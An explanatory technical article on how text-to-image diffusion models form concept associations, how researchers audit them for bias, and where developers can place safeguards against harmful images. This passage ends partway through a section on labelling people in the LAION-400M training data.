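# How text-to-image models link concepts, and how to steer them away from harmful images without losing benign uses

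## How a prompt becomes an image, and where a safeguard can act

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train such models on very large collections of captioned images, from which the model learns what things look like and which things tend to appear together. It therefore adds details that the prompt doesn't mention. A prompt for a person jogging, for example, produces a runner of a particular age and sex, in particular clothes, with a street or park in the background. Most of these additions are harmless, and users would find it tiresome to specify them all. Others repeat stereotypes, and some introduce violent or sexual content that nothing in the prompt suggested.

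Developers want to prevent harmful images without affecting benign ones. Even small error rates matter because so many images are made. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, so an outcome with odds of one in a million would occur about 4,000 times a week. Which harmful images a safeguard can catch, and which benign ones it spoils, depends a good deal on where in the process it acts.

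### From noise to a picture

Most published experiments on these questions used Stable Diffusion, a family of models that Stability AI first released in 2022. Stable Diffusion is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and change them, whereas people can use a closed-weight model only through its maker's service. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced Stable Diffusion's design.

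*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "monkey with hat walking" as an illustration. The text encoder turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers that the image generator can use. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder was CLIP, a network that other researchers had already trained to match pictures with captions. The generator starts from random noise and works on a small compressed grid called a latent, and a separate decoder then expands the finished latent into a full picture. Rombach and colleagues chose compression to save computing, because the strongest models that worked directly on pixels took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train.

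The generator's one skill is estimating noise. In training, it receives a compressed image with a known amount of noise mixed in, along with the caption, and it has to predict the noise. The training procedure adjusts the network to make this error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy latent at step t, y is the caption, τ_θ is the text encoder, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The formula does not distinguish what the caption names from what often appears alongside it. If most photographs captioned "monkey with hat" also showed a red waistcoat, associating the caption with red waistcoats would help the network predict the noise, and training would reinforce that association.

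To make a new picture, the model estimates the noise in a random latent, subtracts a little of it, and repeats. Tang and colleagues used 30 steps. In a picture of a monkey, for example, the shape generally appears in the early steps and the fur in the later ones.

The words enter at every step through cross-attention layers. Each patch of the latent produces a query (Q), each word produces a key (K) and a value (V), and the layer computes

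$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the match between a patch and each word into weights that add up to one, so every patch receives a blend of the words' values, with the best-matching words dominating. Tang and colleagues added these weights up over all layers and steps to get a heat map for each word. For "monkey" the map should light up the monkey, and mostly such maps do. Against outlines of common objects that people had drawn by hand, the best setting reached an average overlap of about 65% (the shared area divided by the combined area).

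The maps also show that a word can affect parts of the image it doesn't describe. With the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the influence of "rusty" spread over the whole scene and the shed came out dirty. When the researchers held the layout fixed and replaced "rusty" with "wooden", the shed turned wooden too. The model also has trouble drawing two similar things together. Given "a giraffe and a zebra", it tended to draw only one of them. Across 1,000 prompts that named two objects, both appeared 52% of the time when the objects were of the same kind and 61% when they were not. The adjective result comes from a handful of prompts, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this spread is desirable, since rusty shovels are often found in rusty places.

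### The generators of 2026

Current models differ from this picture in several ways. Most leading systems now use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, instead of Stable Diffusion's older U-Net (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, *i1*, 2026). These models are trained with flow matching. In one variant, rectified flow, the model learns straight paths from noise to image and so needs fewer steps (*DiTailed*, 2026). Text encoders have moved from CLIP to T5, a text-only network, and most recently to full language models. Many generators also run attention over words and image patches together in a single sequence, so a method built for separate cross-attention layers needs to be adapted.

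Prompt rewriting may be the change that matters most for concept associations. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long, detailed captions produces a stronger model that does worse on short prompts, and that having a language model expand the prompt first makes up much of the difference. The generator then no longer receives the text the user typed, and if the image contains something the user didn't ask for, either model could have added it. Commercial products go further. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of the chat model itself, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that reasons and searches the web before generating an image.

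Qualitative results from Stable Diffusion probably still apply fairly well to newer models, because these also learn from captioned images and many use the same guidance technique. Specific percentages are less likely to carry over, and outsiders have limited means of checking them. They can generate images with a closed-weight model but cannot inspect its internals, and most leading open-weight models are released without their training data.

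### Classifier-free guidance

A model that only follows the steps above tends to follow its prompt weakly. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, a way of strengthening a prompt's effect by pushing generation away from what the model would draw without it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it with a small change to training: they dropped the label that said what the image showed from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to estimate noise both with and without a description. At each step of generation the model makes both estimates and combines them. In the notation of Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, lightly simplified,

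$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\bigr)$$

The first term is the noise estimate with no prompt, and ε_θ(z_t, c) is the estimate with the encoded prompt c. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale s multiplies that difference. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes, and at s = 1 the result is the ordinary prompted estimate. Above 1, the result moves past the prompted estimate, further from the unprompted one. For example, if the estimates for one number in the latent are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 (the default that Tang and colleagues used) gives 0.95. Ho and Salimans use a weight w instead, where s = 1 + w.

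The price is variety. Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance improves individual images and makes the set of them less diverse. There is a reason to expect it to strengthen associations as well. The bracket contains everything that the prompt makes more likely, including things it doesn't name. In the idealised version of the theory, guidance samples from

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid c) \;\propto\; p(z \mid c)\left[\frac{p(z \mid c)}{p(z)}\right]^{w}$$

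If two outcomes are equally common without a prompt and the prompt shifts the odds to 60 to 40, the formula at s = 7.5 shifts them to roughly 95 to 5. Real models follow the formula only loosely, and Ho and Salimans warn that a network's estimates need not match it, so the example shows only the direction of the effect. The same method can also steer an image away from unwanted content. Replacing the unprompted estimate with one for text naming what should not appear makes that text a negative prompt.

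### One prompt, many pictures

Generation starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. For each prompt, the model has learned a probability distribution over pictures, p(image | prompt), and each picture it generates is one sample from that distribution.

*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies this distribution by generating many images per prompt and using an object detector to list what each one contains. A concept here is anything a person or a detector can name in an image, such as an object, an attribute, an activity or a kind of person. A concept association is a model's tendency to draw one concept when the prompt names another. One small experiment prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for photos of a young, middle-aged or old person who was jogging, sprinting or running. Roughly 60% of the jogging pictures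 contained a woman and about 80% of the running pictures contained a man, though the prompts didn't specify gender.

Someone who generated a single jogging picture had about a two-in-five chance of getting one without a woman, and might have concluded that most of the model's jogging pictures don't show women. Ten pictures are also too few, since the margin of error on a 60% share is then around 30 percentage points; with a hundred it is about 10. Rare outcomes are even harder to find. If 1% of a prompt's pictures contain something unwanted, more than a third of all batches of a hundred will include no such picture, so a developer who sees nothing wrong in a few samples has learned very little about rare outcomes.

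### Combining concepts

Models can also combine things that never appeared together in their training data, an ability called composition. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) includes a test with a cow jumping over a candlestick. A search of the training captions found two that contained both "cow" and "candlestick", including one about a page of heraldic crests in an old book, but neither described that scene. This check requires searchable training data, so nobody could tell whether the prompt was new to SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model in the same comparison.

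Tang and colleagues shuffled the nouns among ordinary captions to describe scenes that were probably not in the model's training data. The heat maps still located common objects almost as well, with an overlap of about 61%, compared with 65% for the realistic captions. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) concludes that diffusion models hold reusable "concept prototypes" that they can recombine. Its tests use new combinations of familiar concepts, so they don't show whether a model can draw a concept it wasn't trained on.

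Much of these models' usefulness comes from their ability to combine concepts, since people often ask for scenes that no one has photographed. This ability also complicates safety, because concepts that are each benign can combine into a harmful image, and a safeguard that checks them one at a time may allow them all.

### Where a safeguard can act

There are five places to intervene between the collection of images and the user's screen.

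- In the training data, developers can leave out images before the model learns from them, up to removing every image of a chosen concept (concept filtering).
- In the weights, they can alter a finished model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept, which is known as concept erasure.
- At the prompt, a service can refuse the request or rewrite it before the generator receives it.
- During generation, guidance can push the emerging picture away from an unwanted concept.
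- Once the image is finished, a classifier can inspect it and withhold it from the user.

Commercial services usually combine several of these safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists filters on the training data, a language model that refuses requests before they reach the image generator, and a monitor that checks the text, any uploaded images and the output. OpenAI tested the full system on prompts it had written to provoke violations. With one of the product's two models, about 1.1% of the prompts ended in a violating image that the safeguards would have let through. The share of prompts blocked varied widely by subject. The safeguards blocked 89% of the prompts for sexual content but 12% for hate, where the other 88% led to an acceptable image. Because every prompt was adversarial, these figures don't measure how often the same safeguards block ordinary requests.

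Where a safeguard acts also affects who can remove it. Checks on the prompt and the finished image are separate from the model, so anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can leave them out. Safeguards made by changing the training data or the weights are part of the model itself, although anyone with the weights may be able to undo them by training it further.

### What counts as harmful

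All of these safeguards need a line between harmful and benign images, and no universal one exists. Schramowski and colleagues start with images that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety, and narrow this broad description to seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that judgments vary between cultures and over time. OpenAI's categories overlap with theirs but also include political content and religious satire, which many people would defend as legitimate speech.

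Whether an image is harmful also depends on context. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a nude in the style of an oil painting may be acceptable to an adult artist but a problem when the user is a child. Context hardly matters for some content, most clearly child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether a camera or a model produced it. For most other content, the workable definition is that an image is harmful if the policy in force where someone is using the model forbids it, and benign if that policy allows it. The same refusal can therefore be correct in a children's app and an over-refusal (the refusal of a benign prompt) in a tool for illustrators.

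The line between harmful and benign has to be drawn in images as well as in words. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts written by real users, selected as likely to produce inappropriate pictures. An automatic toxicity score flagged the wording of only 1.5% of them, but the researchers' classifiers marked 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them as inappropriate. Because of how the prompts were selected, the 39% is no guide to everyday use. The researchers also estimated that their classifiers wrongly flagged about 9% of images. Even after a generous correction for those errors, inappropriate images were far more common than prompts flagged as toxic.

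## Measuring which concepts a model draws together

Abdel Magid and colleagues developed a procedure called Concept2Concept for finding a model's concept associations. It needs only prompts and finished pictures, so it works on closed-weight models as well as open-weight ones. There are five steps:

1. Choose a prompt distribution (the set of prompts for the audit, with the weight each one gets) and draw N prompts from it.
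2. Generate K images for each prompt, changing only the starting noise.
3. Run an object detector on every image to get a list of the concepts in it, each with a box around the region where it appears.
4. Calculate how often each concept appears and which concepts appear together.
5. Look at the boxed regions behind any surprising number.

The last step reveals both detector mistakes and differences that a shared label hides. In one of the paper's experiments, the label "jacket" covered garments of quite different styles and colours.

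### Choosing the prompts

A model has no single frequency for a concept. The share of its pictures that contain women is one number for portraits of professionals and another for people jogging, so the choice of prompts largely settles what an audit measures. Abdel Magid and colleagues match the prompts to the purpose:

| Purpose of the audit | Prompts |
|---|---|
| See how a model draws particular concepts | A small hand-written set that varies those concepts |
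| Check or extend a published result | The earlier study's prompts, such as about 300 professions from US labour statistics |
| Put numbers on a qualitative study | New prompts that expand on its findings |
| Audit a dataset of human preferences | The dataset's real user prompts, with the images users chose |
| Audit a synthetic training set | The class labels that served as prompts |

Weighting prompts equally suits a comparison between them, but an estimate of what users see needs to weight prompts by how often people use them. Averages can also hide a strong association. If half the prompts give 90% women and the other half give 10%, the average is 50%, which looks balanced. In *TIBET*, Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to audits that report one average over many prompts.

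### Turning labels into associations

Write $C_{i,k}$ for the set of concepts that the detector finds in the k-th image of prompt i. Concept frequency is the share of all images that contain concept c:

$$P(c) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[c \in C_{i,k}]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, so a picture with three dogs counts once. Co-occurrence is the share of images that contain both of two concepts:

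$$P(c,c') = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[c, c' \in C_{i,k}]$$

A high co-occurrence may only mean that both concepts are common. In a set of portraits, nearly everything co-occurs with "face". Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore suggest sorting the pairs by support, confidence and lift, which are standard measures for finding items that tend to go together:

$$\text{support}(A,B)=P(A,B) \qquad \text{confidence}(A\to B)=\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)} \qquad \text{lift}(A,B)=\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

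In an invented audit of 1,000 images, 200 show A, 150 show B and 90 show both. Support is 90/1,000 = 0.09. Confidence from A to B is 90/200 = 0.45, so a picture with A has a 45% chance of also showing B. Confidence from B to A is 90/150 = 0.6. Lift is 0.09/(0.2 × 0.15) = 3, so the pair appears three times as often as it would if A and B were unrelated.

Lift falls below 1 when a combination appears less often than it would by chance. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight models that generate faces, found this for young Black women. They would have made up 5.27% of the faces if age, gender and race were independent. Their share averaged 1.3% in four of the models, about a quarter of that, and was zero in the other four.

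Lift is unreliable for rare concepts. If A and B each appear in only 20 of the 1,000 images, they would appear together by chance in 0.4 images on average, so a single image with both gives a lift of 2.5. Requiring a minimum support removes such pairs, but it also removes real associations that are rare, some of which may be harmful.

Pooling different prompts can produce lift between concepts that are unrelated within each kind of prompt. Suppose that in the invented audit, all the pictures with A or B came from the half of the prompts about beaches. Within those 500 images, A appears 40% of the time and B 30%, so if they were unrelated, 60 images would show both. The lift over the full thousand would still be 2, because both concepts appear only in the beach images. In the example, 90 images show both, so the lift within the beach prompts is only 1.5. A careful auditor calculates lift separately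 for each prompt before concluding that one concept makes another more likely to appear.

The remaining measure, stability, shows whether a concept appears whatever the prompt or only for certain prompts. It is the coefficient of variation, the spread of a concept's frequency across prompts divided by its average:

$$CV(c) = \frac{\sigma_c}{P(c)}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(P(c \mid t_i) - P(c)\bigr)^2}$$

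Here P(c | t_i) is the concept's frequency among the images for prompt t_i. In another invented example, a concept's frequencies over three prompts are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, the spread is about 0.36, and the coefficient is about 0.89. Abdel Magid and colleagues call concepts with a low coefficient persistent and those with a high one triggered, because certain prompts bring them out.

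They calculate stability only for concepts above a chosen frequency, which is sensible because sampling noise makes rare concepts look unstable. A concept with a true frequency of 5% for every prompt is perfectly stable, but with ten images per prompt, its measured frequency will vary between 0%, 10% and 20%, and the coefficient will be around 1.4. With a hundred images per prompt, it would still be above 0.4.

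### How many images an audit needs

The usual 95% margin of error for a frequency p measured on n independent images is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 60% share measured on 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many images. Comparing two prompts with the same precision also takes more images, because both measurements are uncertain. If one prompt gives 60% and another gives 50%, each on 100 images, the margin on the ten-point difference is about 14 points, so the two prompts may not differ at all.

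Comparing many pairs of concepts also produces false alarms. A detector that finds 1,000 concepts yields almost half a million pairs, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 25,000 of them even if no real associations existed. Surprising pairs from a first batch are best treated as guesses to check on newly generated images.

### Jogging, running and the choice of detector

Abdel Magid and colleagues gave equal weight to the nine combinations of age and action in their experiment with joggers and runners. Besides the gender gap between jogging (about 60% women) and running (about 80% men), they found differences in clothing, and "boy" tended to appear with sprinting. According to the main text, the paper's model audits used Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the detailed settings for this experiment list SDXL-Lightning, a fast, four-step version of Stable Diffusion XL, with classifier-free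 guidance switched off.

The settings also list 300 images, apparently for each prompt, since the paper elsewhere gives a total of roughly 3,000. That makes about 900 images per action, with a margin of error of around three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between jogging and running. The experiment is strong evidence about this model and these prompts, but it doesn't establish that "jogging" has the same effect in longer prompts or other models.

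The detector was Florence-2, an open-vocabulary model, which means it can name things outside a fixed list of categories. In the mode used here, it writes a caption and then locates the things the caption mentions, so anything the caption leaves out is not counted.

The researchers ran five detectors on the same images to find out how much the choice of detector mattered. Florence-2 found the most distinct concepts and was also the smallest. DETR detects only a fixed list of everyday objects, so it was of little use for a broad audit. GroundingDINO and OWLv2 need a text description, and they gave clearly different results even when given the same captions. Kosmos-2 is larger and slower than Florence-2.

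This comparison counts concepts without checking whether they are correct. A detector that reports objects that aren't there, or that labels the same garment a jacket, a coat and a windbreaker, would score well. The comparison is better evidence for using Florence-2 to explore what might be in a set of images than for trusting any percentage it produces. An auditor would want to check a sample of the labels by hand before relying on a percentage.

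### Two attempts to replicate gender studies

The same researchers repeated two earlier studies of gender in pictures of professions. For both, they generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, in place of an object detector, and asked it for the person's gender.

The replication used prompts from *Stable Bias*, a study by Luccioni and colleagues, of the form "Portrait photo of a [adjective] [profession]". In the generated images, 28.4% of the people were women, close to the original 31.1%. For Try Before You Bias, a tool introduced in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), the replication found 19.6% women, compared with 31.6% originally.

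Abdel Magid and colleagues think the likely reason is that many of the images contained no detectable person. A question about "this person's gender" may still get an answer when nobody is there. They also point out that the original figure covers many prompts that don't involve professions. Vice and colleagues used 369 prompts about 123 subjects, 40 of them professions, so about two thirds of the prompts were of the type "a person wearing a watch". The model version also differs. The original figure is for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but Vice and colleagues measured 41.3% women for version 1.5, so even a change of version can move the result by ten points. With so many differences, we can infer little from the mismatch about whether either measurement is wrong.

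Prompts probably explain another disagreement as well. Most of the results that Vice and colleagues collected for Stable Diffusion show a majority of men, between 58% and 71%. The exception is a study by Naik and Nushi that found 66% women. Vice and colleagues object that its 50 images are too few, but the margin of error for a sample that size is about 13 points, which isn't enough to turn a third into two thirds. The difference seems more likely to come from Naik and Nushi's prompts, which asked for a person or a portrait of a person without naming a profession, and from their use of human raters to label the images.

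Judging whether any of these shares of women is too high or too low requires a separate argument about what the pictures are for. Abdel Magid and colleagues compare their figures with US labour statistics, in which women are 47% of workers, and acknowledge that this favours one country's perspective. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of such audits, finds that many take equal representation as the target without justifying it.

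### Audits that start from questions

Instead of listing everything in an image, researchers can decide in advance what to ask about it. In *OpenBias* (2024), a language model reads a set of captions and proposes possible biases, each with a question and possible answers. A text-to-image model then generates images from the captions, a question-answering model answers the questions about them, and a severity score measures how unevenly the answers are distributed. The score can cover all captions together or each caption separately. The question-answering model agreed with a dedicated face classifier 93% of the time for gender, 72% for age and 56% for race. Agreement with human judgments was 67%.

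Chinchure and colleagues go further and compare each prompt with altered versions of itself. For "a philosopher", GPT-3 proposes dimensions such as gender or culture and writes a variant for each alternative, for example one specifying a Native American philosopher. The image generator makes 48 pictures for the original and 48 for each variant, and a question-answering model lists the concepts in each set. The Concept Association Score (CAS) measures how far two sets overlap:

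$$CAS = \frac{\sum_c \min(w_c, w'_c)}{\sum_c \max(w_c, w'_c)}$$

where w_c and w′_c are the counts of concept c in the two sets. In an invented case, suppose the 48 original pictures contain 40 men, 8 women and 24 pairs of glasses. A variant that asks for a woman gives 4 men, 44 women and 20 pairs of glasses, and its score is 32/108, or about 0.3. A variant that asks for a man gives 48 men and 24 pairs of glasses and scores 64/80, or 0.8. The unmodified prompt therefore behaves much more like a request for a man. A second score, based on the mean absolute deviation (MAD), summarises how unequal the variants' overlaps are. For "a philosopher" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, culture, gender and facial expression came out as the strongest biases, with mostly Greek philosophers.

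The question-answering model got about 18% of its answers wrong. When Chinchure and colleagues simulated errors at that rate, CAS changed by about 5% and MAD by 13%. But the simulation spread the errors randomly across images. A model that regularly mistakes long-haired men for women makes errors in the same direction, and those don't cancel out. The human check is moderately encouraging, since MAD had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of bias. The correlation was only 0.07 when the researchers compared the images by CLIP similarity instead of listing concepts.

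Both tools can measure only the biases that a person or a model has already proposed. People agreed with 90% of the biases GPT-3 proposed for TIBET, but GPT-3 proposed only 54% of the ones people identified. Among social biases such as gender and age, it proposed 87%, so most of what it missed was incidental. *OpenBias* also misses biases. *MineTheGap* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", for which *OpenBias* proposed the type of animal and the basket's material as possible biases, then discarded both because the prompt already specified them. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 31% for *OpenBias* and 92% for its own method, but it used its own benchmark, which includes details such as spiky hair that *OpenBias* was never designed to find.

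Abdel Magid and colleagues argue that this makes question-based tools partly closed, and that it is better to list whatever appears in the images. That seems right for discovering unknown associations. A fixed question has an advantage for tracking one known association across models, because every image gets an answer in the same form. The replications above used one for that purpose.

### An association test without labels

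Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *T2IAT*, avoid naming the contents of images altogether. Their model is the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, for example flowers with pleasant words. In the image version, a neutral prompt such as "a person focusing on career" produces one set of pictures, and versions that mention men or women produce two more. The image encoder of CLIP turns each picture into a vector, and the association of a neutral picture x is

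$$\text{Asc}(x) = \underset{a}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x, a) - \underset{b}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x, b)$$

where a runs over the pictures of men, b over the pictures of women, and cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. A positive value means that x resembles the pictures of men more. The test statistic is the average association for career pictures minus the average for family pictures. To see whether chance could explain it, the researchers shuffled the career and family pictures 1,000 times and counted how often the difference came out larger. They also report an effect size, the difference divided by the spread of the individual associations, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

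Four of the eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave results that chance would rarely produce. Flowers were closer to pleasant images than insects were (effect size 1.49), careers were closer to men than family was (0.64), and straight people were closer to pleasant images than gay people were (1.11). Dark skin was closer to pleasant images than light skin was (1.24), the reverse of the familiar prejudice. The other four differences could easily be chance. One of them compared names common among European Americans and African Americans, with a p-value of 0.27, so it gives little support to the paper's conclusion that the model has inter-racial bias.

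The test's main advantage is that it works on pictures with no clearly visible person, where men and women cannot be counted. However, its scores are hard to interpret. The career result is a difference of 0.026 in average similarity, which could mean that the career pictures contain more men or only that they contain more suits and offices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may also add associations of its own. They asked students to judge some of the same images, and the students' judgments had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the automatic scores.

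### Scores from captions

Try Before You Bias aims to measure bias in general, without a list of groups or questions. BLIP writes a caption for each image, and a filter reduces the prompt and the caption to their main words. Vice and colleagues then compute three scores. Distribution bias measures whether a few words dominate the captions. Miss rate is the share of images that a classifier judges not to match the prompt. The remaining score, Jaccard hallucination, compares the set X of things in the prompt with the set Y of things in the caption:

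$$H_J = \text{mean}\left(1 - \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}\right)$$

If the prompt is "a dog on a beach" and the caption mentions a dog, a beach and a ball, one of the three things is unmatched, so the picture scores 1/3. The score rises when the model adds something or leaves something out.

To test the scores, Vice and colleagues tampered with models so that they drew well-known brands in response to words such as "burger" or "coffee". With prompts that contained those words, all three scores moved in the expected direction for all four models. But with a general set of prompts, the most heavily altered version of DeepFloyd-IF was rated least biased on distribution bias of the twelve models tested, although its miss rate had risen from under 1% to 51%. This score can improve as a model gets worse, because a model that draws many kinds of wrong thing has an even distribution of words.

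These scores take little enough compute to compare many models. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used them on public models and found a trade-off between artistic style and measured bias. The hallucination score may account for part of this trade-off, because it treats a harmless decorative addition the same way as a stereotype. An auditor can rank models by a single score, but has to examine the individual concepts to learn what a model adds.

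### Do associations survive a change of scene?

Most of these audits use bare prompts such as "a photo of a nurse", but real requests usually include a setting. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the setting matters for newer models. It used prompts for 92 occupations with no setting, a related setting (a doctor in a clinic) and an unrelated one (a doctor in a supermarket). Four models, FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, generated 66,240 images from 1,656 prompts. GPT-5-mini then labelled 30 attributes, including gender, clothing, lighting and camera angle.

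Taking people out of their workplaces barely changed the gender associations. Dancers were women in 98 to 100% of the images, depending on the model, and nurses in 99%. Mechanics were men in 94 to 100%. Clothing and tools varied more, but many also persisted, such as gloves for welders and aprons for bakers. The doctor's coat persisted in only two of the four models.

Kolli and colleagues also measured how concentrated each attribute was overall, using

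$$BI = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log n}$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the labels (a measure of how spread out they are) and n is the number of possible labels. The score is 0 if all labels are equally common and 1 if only one ever appears. When they pooled all occupations, average concentration rose from 0.452 without context to 0.499 in unrelated contexts. When they calculated it for each occupation and then took the average, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

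Both results can be true at once. Imagine that a model draws farmers outdoors 90% of the time and clerks indoors 90% of the time. The pooled images are half indoors and half outdoors, for a concentration of 0, while each occupation on its own has a concentration of 0.53. If an unrelated setting makes both groups 80% indoors, the pooled figure rises to 0.28 and the separate figures fall to 0.28. The occupations have become more alike, even though each has become a little more varied. Kolli and colleagues interpret their result as this kind of pull towards a shared default. Some of that pull may come from their prompts, because the unrelated settings were everyday places such as parks and kitchens that suit any occupation, while the related settings differed from job to job. The largest pooled increase was in scene attributes, which is consistent with the prompts having this effect.

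Two other numbers in the paper need careful reading. One is a consistency score, which divides a label's frequency by one plus its range across contexts, in percentage points. A label that appears in every image scores 100, but FLUX.1's female dancers, at 98% with a range of four points, score under 20. Small fluctuations largely determine the ranking, so the raw frequencies are more informative. The other is the 93% of associations between occupations and labels that didn't change significantly when the researchers reworded the prompt or swapped its details. The average label tested appeared in only 1.2% of images, and a statistical test would miss most real changes in labels that rare. The evidence that associations persist is much better for common labels, especially gender.

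### What detectors miss and distort

Every method here relies on another model to label the images, and the accuracy of those labels depends on the attribute. Kolli and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's labels on images whose prompts stated the attribute. The gender labels matched the prompt at least 99% of the time for all four generators. Skin tone labels matched for 100% of Qwen-Image's images but only 50% of FLUX.1's, and camera framing labels matched about 60% of the time. Some mismatches may have occurred because the generator didn't follow the prompt. Either way, claims about skin tone in FLUX.1 need much more checking than claims about gender.

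Labelling looks easier than it is when the test images are clear cases. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three classifiers on 1,832 generated faces and found that they agreed strongly with one another. The faces all came from prompts that named a single race and gender for everyone in the picture, so few were probably ambiguous. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) reports that its classifier labelled more images as Hispanic than human raters did, and that shadows and lighting can distort automatic measurements of skin tone.

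Abdel Magid and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably tell gender or ethnicity from a picture. Labels for generated people also can't be checked, because there is no real person whose identity could confirm them. A label such as "woman" therefore measures how the picture would probably look to viewers. Such labels are still useful for studying stereotypes, which also work through appearance, but an audit that relies on them can easily miss or misclassify people who don't fit the detector's categories.

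Object detectors also miss style, because they detect things with a specific location, and the look of a Van Gogh painting is spread over the entire canvas. Abdel Magid and colleagues say their method can't capture such qualities. Object detectors likewise miss mood, and they miss a demeaning portrayal of someone if every object in the picture is innocuous.

Using several labelling models helps to some extent. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) calculated bias scores with three different vision-language models and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 between the models' scores. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so agreement with people is the better test. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), the correlation between human and automatic ratings of stereotyping was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age, and between 0.51 and 0.60 for less visible categories. Even in the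 easier categories, the automatic rating of a single image can be badly wrong. People gave one picture of someone driving a golf cart a stereotype rating of 4.25, while one of the models gave it 0.

Errors of this sort can also create associations. A detector that has learned that nurses are usually women may label an ambiguous nurse as a woman, and auditors will then attribute the detector's association to the image generator. Such errors are less likely to explain a large effect. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* argues that if the true distribution matched the reference population, the classifier's errors would have to be as large as the disparities it found. A gender labeller that is right 99% of the time makes far too few errors to explain a 99% association between nurses and women, but errors in labelling skin tone could explain a gap of five points.

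False positives can greatly inflate the measured frequency of rare concepts, and harmful content is often rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's images contain something harmful, and that a detector flags 90% of harmful images (its true positive rate) and 3% of benign ones (its false positive rate). Out of 10,000 images, it will flag 90 harmful ones and 297 benign ones. The audit's estimated frequency would be 3.9%, almost four times the true figure, and about three quarters of the flagged images would be harmless.

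## Finding where an association comes from

An audit can show that a model draws nurses as women, but not why. The association might come from the training images, the text encoder or the image generator, and a developer who wants to change it needs to know which. Most of the evidence is correlational, meaning that two measurements rise and fall together. Evidence is causal when a researcher changes one thing, holds everything else fixed, and finds that the pictures change as predicted. Correlations help researchers decide where to look, but they can't establish that changing the suspected cause would change the pictures.

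### Counting people in the training data

Earlier comparisons between models and their training data relied on small samples or on substitutes such as labour statistics. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) instead labelled the people in an entire dataset, LAION-400M, which is a public collection of captioned images from the web. They used the nearly 376 million images they could download.

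An object detector drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels don't reliably match human ones below that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three multimodal language models then labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers chose 100,000 boxes from this sample, with the three models agreeing on almost all of them, and used them to train a small classifier that labelled the rest.

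Two annotators checked the classifier's labels on 648 images. The classifier never confused women with men, but it sometimes assigned a gender, apparently based on clothing, where the annotators chose "unclear". Relying on clothing could make the data look more stereotyped than it is, but the check found no severe or systematic errors.

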